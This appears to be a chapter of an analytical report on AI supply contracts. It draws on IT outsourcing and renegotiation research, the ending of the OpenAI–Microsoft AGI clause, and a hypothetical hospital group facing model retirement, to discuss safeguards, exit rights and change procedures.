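The two parties to a contract can agree to drop any safeguard in it, even one that benefits outsiders more than it costs the parties. Suppose a safeguard costs the deployer $10 million a year in lost business and spares outsiders $15 million in expected harm. The developer cares enough about those outsiders to value the safeguard at $4 million. Keeping it is better overall, but the deployer can pay the developer $6 million to give it up. Both parties then gain, while outsiders face the additional $15 million in expected harm.

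Suppose a hospital group's contract with an AI developer requires the group to stop using AI summaries in intensive care after a serious error until an independent reviewer has tested the model. The wards are short of staff and the developer wants the revenue, so the two sides waive the test by email. The intensive care patients never agreed to the waiver and won't hear about it.

It is unclear how much the public lost when the AGI clause ended. The reported definition of AGI was based on profit, so the clause might never have applied to a dangerous model. Even if it had, it would only have kept AGI from Microsoft, and nothing in the published terms stopped OpenAI itself from selling the technology. Some outsiders gained from the April deal, because a company that keeps its data with another cloud provider can now buy OpenAI's products there.

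Outsiders who objected to OpenAI's wider move towards profit had little success. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it millions of dollars, sued the company and Altman. In May 2026 jurors found that he had waited too long to bring his claims, including one for breach of a charitable trust, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Several non-profit groups had asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the restructuring, but neither did.

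One reply to the outsider problem is that regulators, not counterparties, should be expected to protect the public. Microsoft had no duty to care how OpenAI used AGI and had good commercial reasons to want the clause gone. A public official can consider people outside the contract, and the two companies can't settle the matter by paying each other. The attorneys general did win some concessions in 2025, and California's, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that his office had secured them to ensure that OpenAI uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose and puts safety first.

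This reply is right about who should make the final decision, but it assumes that a regulator is watching. The attorneys general reviewed the restructuring in October 2025, when the panel was still part of the deal. The companies mentioned no such review when they announced the April terms. State officials also had unusual power over OpenAI because a charity controlled it, which is not the case for most developers. Regulators can also go too far, as Anthropic would argue they did with the order that took Fable 5 offline.

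OpenAI's own structure now gives outsiders some protection that doesn't depend on Microsoft's consent. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, and a Foundation committee oversees safety across the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly overseeing themselves.

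A law could help without deciding what each contract should contain. It could require the parties to tell a regulator before they weaken a term that protects other people, and to explain why. The hospitals would then have to report that they were waiving the intensive-care test, and a health regulator could object. Companies would complain about the paperwork and argue over which terms count, but the regulator would at least know that a safeguard had gone. Willison and Foley had to work out from five words in an announcement that the AGI clause was gone.

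## What does outsourcing show about flexible terms and renegotiation?

A trigger makes the two sides renegotiate, but it doesn't guarantee a better deal. Companies that outsource their information technology (IT) have faced this problem for decades. They pay another firm, the vendor, to run their data centres, maintain their software or build new systems, and the technology often changes before the contract ends.

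*Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement* (Shi and Susarla, 2009) uses such contracts from companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The median contract lasted 48 months, and customers often came to need features that nobody had specified. IT systems tend to be highly specific to each company, so a new vendor has a lot to learn before it can take over. IT outsourcing is probably the closest mature comparison to AI model supply, although the hospital group's order form lasts only two years and its model changes faster.

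In Shi and Susarla's model, the customer's dependence raises the price of every change. Suppose the customer needs a change that the contract doesn't cover. Its vendor could make it for $1 million, and the best rival would need $2 million. If the customer and the vendor split the difference, the price is $1.5 million. But if the vendor has documented its code so badly that a rival would need $3 million, the price is $2 million. The vendor gains 50 cents for every dollar it adds to its rival's costs, so it has a reason to keep its system opaque, use proprietary technology and share its know-how slowly. An AI developer can raise rivals' costs without meaning to, for example by offering fine-tuning that works only on its own base model.

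### Short terms with an option to extend

Susarla, Subramanyam and Karhade (2010), in *Contractual Provisions to Mitigate Holdup*, looked for terms that protect both sides from hold-up. They compared 103 American outsourcing contracts from 1992 to 2005 by level of detail, duration and whether the customer could extend them. Contracts for complex work tended to be shorter and were more likely to include an option to extend. Customers were more likely to renew contracts with this option, and also more likely to renew detailed contracts, according to a summary by a Hong Kong university, HKUST (2010).

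The researchers argue that the prospect of more business makes the vendor invest and bargain fairly. Suppose a vendor could spend $50,000 on tools that help only one customer and would earn the vendor an extra $20,000 a year. Under a two-year contract, it would earn back only $40,000, so it wouldn't invest. If the customer may extend for two more years, and the vendor thinks an extension is as likely as not, the expected return is $60,000 and the investment is worth making.

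Customers seem to have used detailed contracts and extension options together. A student's list of the paper's findings, Ada's *Week7_Susarla et al. (2010)_Ada*, includes a positive association between the two. The researchers' claim, quoted by HKUST, that an extension option can spare both sides the cost of writing extensive contracts may therefore be too hopeful.

Renewal is also an ambiguous sign of success. A customer may renew because it is satisfied or because leaving has become too expensive, and an option to extend makes renewal easier in either case.

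A shorter term would have helped the hospital group even if it had no effect on OpenAI's behaviour. Suppose the group had signed for one year in June 2025, with the right to extend by six months at a time at the same price. It would have extended in June 2026, and its next decision would have come in December, two months after OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o. If the doctors disliked the replacement, the group could have let the agreement lapse and owed nothing for 2027. OpenAI would presumably have charged more for this, since a two-year minimum spend is valuable to it.

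### When both sides gain from reopening

An amendment can correct a mistake that hurts both sides, or one side can use it to take advantage of the other. In *Contractual Flexibility, Rent Seeking, and Renegotiation Design*, Susarla (2012) examined which rights in the original contract are associated with amendments that benefit both sides. She studied 141 IT outsourcing contracts and counted an amendment as beneficial to both sides if it rebalanced their risks or incorporated something they had learned. The data came from securities filings, press releases and trade reports, according to Bhattacharya's student summary, *Susarla et al 2012*, and the comparison group was contracts that the parties completed without renegotiating.

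Three kinds of contractual rights were associated with amendments that helped both sides. The table gives a plausible reason for each association and the nearest equivalent right for the hospital group.

| Right in the contract | Why it might help | Equivalent for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions for flexibility | Both sides expect the terms to move, so a request for change looks less hostile | An agreed procedure for replacing the model |
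| Termination for convenience, which means leaving without giving a reason | The vendor can't ask for too much | Cancelling the rest of the minimum spend when the model is retired |
| The vendor's right to reuse what it learned | The vendor's work keeps some value if the customer leaves | Letting the developer use the group's test cases, rewritten with invented patients |

The example of the $1 million change shows what the second right is worth. A $1 million exit fee would raise the cost of using the rival from $2 million to $3 million, as bad documentation did, and so add $500,000 to the price. A customer that gets the exit fee removed therefore also improves its position in negotiating the price of every later change.

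The third right is a small burden for the hospitals and might interest a developer that wants realistic medical tests. It would be less suitable for a company whose test cases reveal how its product works.

Who decides on the customer's side also seems to matter. *Contract amendments*, a study of professional service contracts, found that later changes were more likely to benefit both sides when the people with expertise also had the right to decide. The effect probably came from how the government buyers, rather than the suppliers, were organised. In the hospital group, this would mean giving the doctors who grade the summaries a say in whether to accept a new model, instead of asking their opinion after the purchasing department has agreed.

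Flexible terms may also cost more. *Aligning flexibility with uncertainty in software development arrangements through a contractual typology* covers 270 software contracts at one bank, where more flexible designs were associated with higher prices, longer projects and more trust. The bank may have been paying for flexibility, or its hardest projects may have both cost more and needed more room for change.

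### Does a detailed contract replace trust?

The manufacturers Macaulay studied planned their deals in detail but seldom looked at the contract afterward. Many researchers concluded that trust and contracts are substitutes, so companies write less down as they trust each other more, and that insisting on detailed terms may signal distrust. A deployer that believed this might hesitate to ask a friendly account manager for a rollback clause.

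Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, surveyed managers about purchases of information services. Managers with more customised contracts also reported more trust and cooperation. The combination was associated with better results, which Poppo and Zenger take as evidence that each supports the other. However, the survey relies on managers' own reports, and a manager who is pleased with a supplier will probably also rate its honesty highly.

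*Complementarity and Evolution of Contractual Provisions* (Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer, 2007) analyses 386 contracts from the files of an IT supplier referred to as Compustar, about a quarter of the total from 1986 to 1998. Most customers were large companies. A typical contract was five pages long and covered a single project, and half the projects took seven weeks or less. Two Compustar engineers rated on a seven-point scale how precisely each contract described the work, and noted whether it planned for contingencies at all. About four in ten contracts did not plan for them.

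One of the contingency clauses would suit an AI agreement well. It set out how to make changes without trying to predict them. Either side could request a change in writing, the request had to state any effect on price and deadline, and neither side could act on it until both had approved it.

Contracts that planned for contingencies described the work in more detail, by about 0.8 points on the scale. When one contract planned for contingencies, the next contract with the same customer also tended to describe the work in more detail, by about half a point. Argyres and colleagues think that working on one kind of clause teaches the parties something useful for the other. For example, listing what could go wrong shows which tasks need a clearer description. The longer Compustar had worked with a customer, the more likely their contracts were to plan for contingencies, which is the opposite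 of what we would expect if trust replaced detailed contracts.

Another possible explanation is that some customers have cautious legal departments that always want everything in writing. Their contracts would be detailed from one project to the next even if nobody learned anything, and the main regressions do not control for such lasting differences between customers.

In the same files, contracts described the work less precisely, by between 0.7 and 1 point, when no quick test could establish its quality. Customers probably needed a precise description most in those cases, and it was also hardest to write. This is discouraging for AI buyers, because no quick test can establish the quality of work such as a summary of a patient's chart.

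An earlier study by Mayer and Argyres (2004) shows the learning more directly. As Argyres and colleagues describe it, two companies in the personal computer industry wrote a series of contracts with each other over nine years. When they ran into unexpected communication problems, they tried different communication clauses until they found a set that worked, and they did the same with contingencies and descriptions of the work. Managers said that the added detail increased their trust, because each side knew what the other expected. But the study covers only one long relationship between two companies.

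In *Reputation and the Dynamics of Contractual Incompleteness*, Beuve and Desrieux (2011) review studies of other industries and find mixed results. Oil companies wrote less complete contracts with drilling firms that they used often, while the US Air Force's contracts for aircraft engines became more complete over time. Their explanation is that a buyer spends too much on drafting when it fears hold-up and can spend less when it has reason to trust the seller.

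For example, suppose an event the contract doesn't cover would cost the buyer $20,000 in disruption, and the seller would take advantage of it to extract another $20,000. Without extra drafting, the chance of this is 50 per cent. Spending $3,000 on lawyers cuts it to 30 per cent, and another $3,000 cuts it to 20 per cent. The second $3,000 prevents only $2,000 of expected disruption, so the two sides together lose by spending it. But it saves the buyer an expected $4,000 when the money the seller would extract is included, so a buyer that doesn't trust the seller spends it. A buyer that knows the seller won't exploit the gap stops after the first $3,000.

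In this model, the buyer may have to learn whether to trust a seller by watching what it does when the contract has a gap. OpenAI gave the hospitals half the notice stated in its policy, so the hospitals have some reason to spend the second $3,000 on their next order form.

Shi and Susarla also found that IT contracts became less complete when the parties expected to do business again. This seems to contradict the Compustar files, but the two findings may concern different parts of a contract. Across Compustar's customers, descriptions of the work became less detailed over the years while plans for contingencies became more common. Partners who know each other may need less description of the work but still want a clear procedure for changing it. If so, guiding principles like those the Vancouver Island hospitals and doctors adopted are best combined with a change procedure.

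### The price of changing terms

Amending a contract takes time and causes trouble even when both sides want the change. The best measurement of that trouble comes from *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014), a study of highway paving in California. The state publishes the quantities of asphalt and other materials it expects a job to need, contractors bid a price for each item, and the lowest total usually wins. The state's estimates are always somewhat wrong, and sometimes the design has to change too.

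Contractors know this and bid accordingly. If they expect an extra $1,000 of pure profit from later changes, competition should push their bids down by $1,000. If they also expect those changes to cause haggling and leave crews idle, they should bid higher to cover the cost. By comparing bids with the changes that followed, the researchers estimated that these adaptation costs, which exclude the work itself, came to 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid, or $225,000 to $420,000 on a $3 million job.

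Disputes over money were especially expensive. In the 2007 version of the paper, which used 414 contracts from 1999 and 2000, Bajari and colleagues estimated that every dollar the state deducted for late or faulty work came with $6.36 of adaptation costs. Contractors raised their bids to cover these expected costs, so a median deduction of $6,118 added almost $40,000 to what the state paid.

The percentages for roads can't be applied to AI models. The state buys each road once, and a design change can stop a crew on site, while an AI developer changes its model for everyone and loses no working time when one hospital has to retest. But disputes probably raise the price for AI customers too, because a developer that expects a customer to dispute every update will charge that customer more from the start. A credit for a faulty filter could also cost both sides more than it is worth if they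 have to argue each time about whether the filter is at fault.

### Did the terms cause the results?

Companies that choose flexible contract terms may differ from those that don't. Suppose that 100 of 200 outsourcing deals are between companies already on good terms, and that these are renewed 80 per cent of the time and the other 100 are renewed 40 per cent of the time, whatever the contract terms. If 80 of the deals between companies on good terms include an option to extend, but only 20 of the others do, then 72 per cent of contracts with the option are renewed, against 48 per cent of those without it. A researcher who couldn't tell which companies were on good terms would find a gap of 24 percentage points, even though the option had no effect on renewal.

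Failed deals are also easy to miss. A Compustar customer that left angry after one project never signed a second contract, so it isn't part of the evidence on how contracts develop between partners. Securities filings mostly include contracts large enough to matter to investors. A company that couldn't get an acceptable right to leave may have kept the work in-house, leaving no contract to study.

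Susarla made statistical corrections for both the choice of terms and the selection of contracts, and her results held. Such corrections usually need something that influences the terms but not the outcome, which is hard to find when the same managers negotiate the terms and manage the outcome. Bajari and colleagues had an unusually good candidate in the state engineer assigned to each road. Individual engineers have some discretion over payments for changes, so the assignment affects how much the contractor receives later. Estimates based on these assignments still showed large adaptation costs.

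The outsourcing studies therefore suggest that flexible terms and good relationships can go together, but they are weaker evidence that adding a flexible term will improve a bad relationship. A deployer can still rely on terms that would help it regardless of the developer's attitude, such as a right to leave without paying the balance.

### Reopened contracts in 2026

Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that customers of IT service firms are reopening contracts early because of AI. Some ask for price cuts of 25 to 30 per cent, while others want more work for the same money or a share of the savings. "AI moves in months; contracts move in years," Sridhar Mantha, who runs a generative AI services business, told her. Biswajit Maity of the research firm Gartner said such renegotiations were becoming more common but not yet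 widespread. Most involve large companies that can measure what AI has saved.

The pressure is greatest where the customer pays for people or hours. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year for five engineers, and AI lets three do the same work for $300,000. A price cut of 25 to 30 per cent gives the customer $125,000 to $150,000 of the $200,000 saved, and the vendor keeps the rest. The vendor may well agree, because some customers are also working out whether their own AI tools let them buy less from vendors. The customer's alternative to the contract has improved, as it did for small biotechnology firms whose alliances were renegotiated when the stock market recovered.

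Model developers face some of the same bargaining. Palazzolo, in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, writes that many big companies are renegotiating their annual contracts with developers. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to persuade customers to commit to spending more. Because the contracts are up for renewal, customers can renegotiate without a triggering event. Models last between one and two years, so an annual term gives a large customer a chance to bargain about roughly every model it uses.

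Both accounts concern money and volume. There is little public evidence that customers have reopened contracts because a model's behaviour changed. The best-documented renegotiation, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, was about permitted uses. One reason may be that price is easier to argue about. Both sides can count engineers or tokens and compare a rival's offer, while a customer that complains about worse summaries first has to prove that they got worse. Customers may also have won better notice or rollback terms without announcing them.

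For some deployers, a model's behaviour matters more than its price. Suppose the hospital group summarises 1,000 charts a day, each 30,000 tokens long, into 300 tokens. At the current rates for Claude Sonnet 5 on Bedrock, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, it pays about $34,500 a year. A 25 per cent discount would save it $8,600. Its doctors would need 380 hours to test one replacement model thoroughly, which would cost $57,000 at $150 an hour. The group would therefore do better to bargain for one fewer forced migration than for a discount. A company that runs millions of cheap customer-service chats could reasonably prefer the discount.

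### Which findings fit AI models

The lessons that apply best are about what the customer can do itself. A hospital group can ask for a short term with options to extend, refuse an exit fee, let its doctors decide on replacement models and improve its order form after each migration. None of this requires the developer to treat its model differently for one customer, though a small buyer may have to pay for the better order form or go without it. Compustar's customers could learn from a new project every few weeks, but the hospitals sign far less often, so they should record what went wrong in the move from GPT-4o while they still remember it.

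Other findings depend on the vendor building something for one customer. The prospect of an extension encourages a vendor to invest in tools for that customer, but OpenAI has little reason to build anything for six hospitals. Compustar could wait for both parties to sign before changing a project, whereas a developer can't wait for thousands of customers to sign before changing a model. The evidence that contracts and trust support each other also comes from companies whose staff worked together, which the staff of a small deployer and its developer seldom do.

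An integrator is much closer to an outsourcing vendor. If the hospitals buy their summarising tool from the firm that supplies their records software, that firm adapts the tool to their wards, wants them to renew and can switch its customers to a new model one at a time. The hospitals could ask it for Compustar's change procedure, under which both sides must approve a new model in writing before the integrator puts it in their tool. The integrator can't keep a model running after the developer switches it off, so the clause needs a date, such as two weeks before the shutdown, after which the integrator can switch the hospitals without their consent. With the 92 days' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, and up to a week for the integrator to pass it on, the hospitals would have at least ten weeks to test the replacement before that date.
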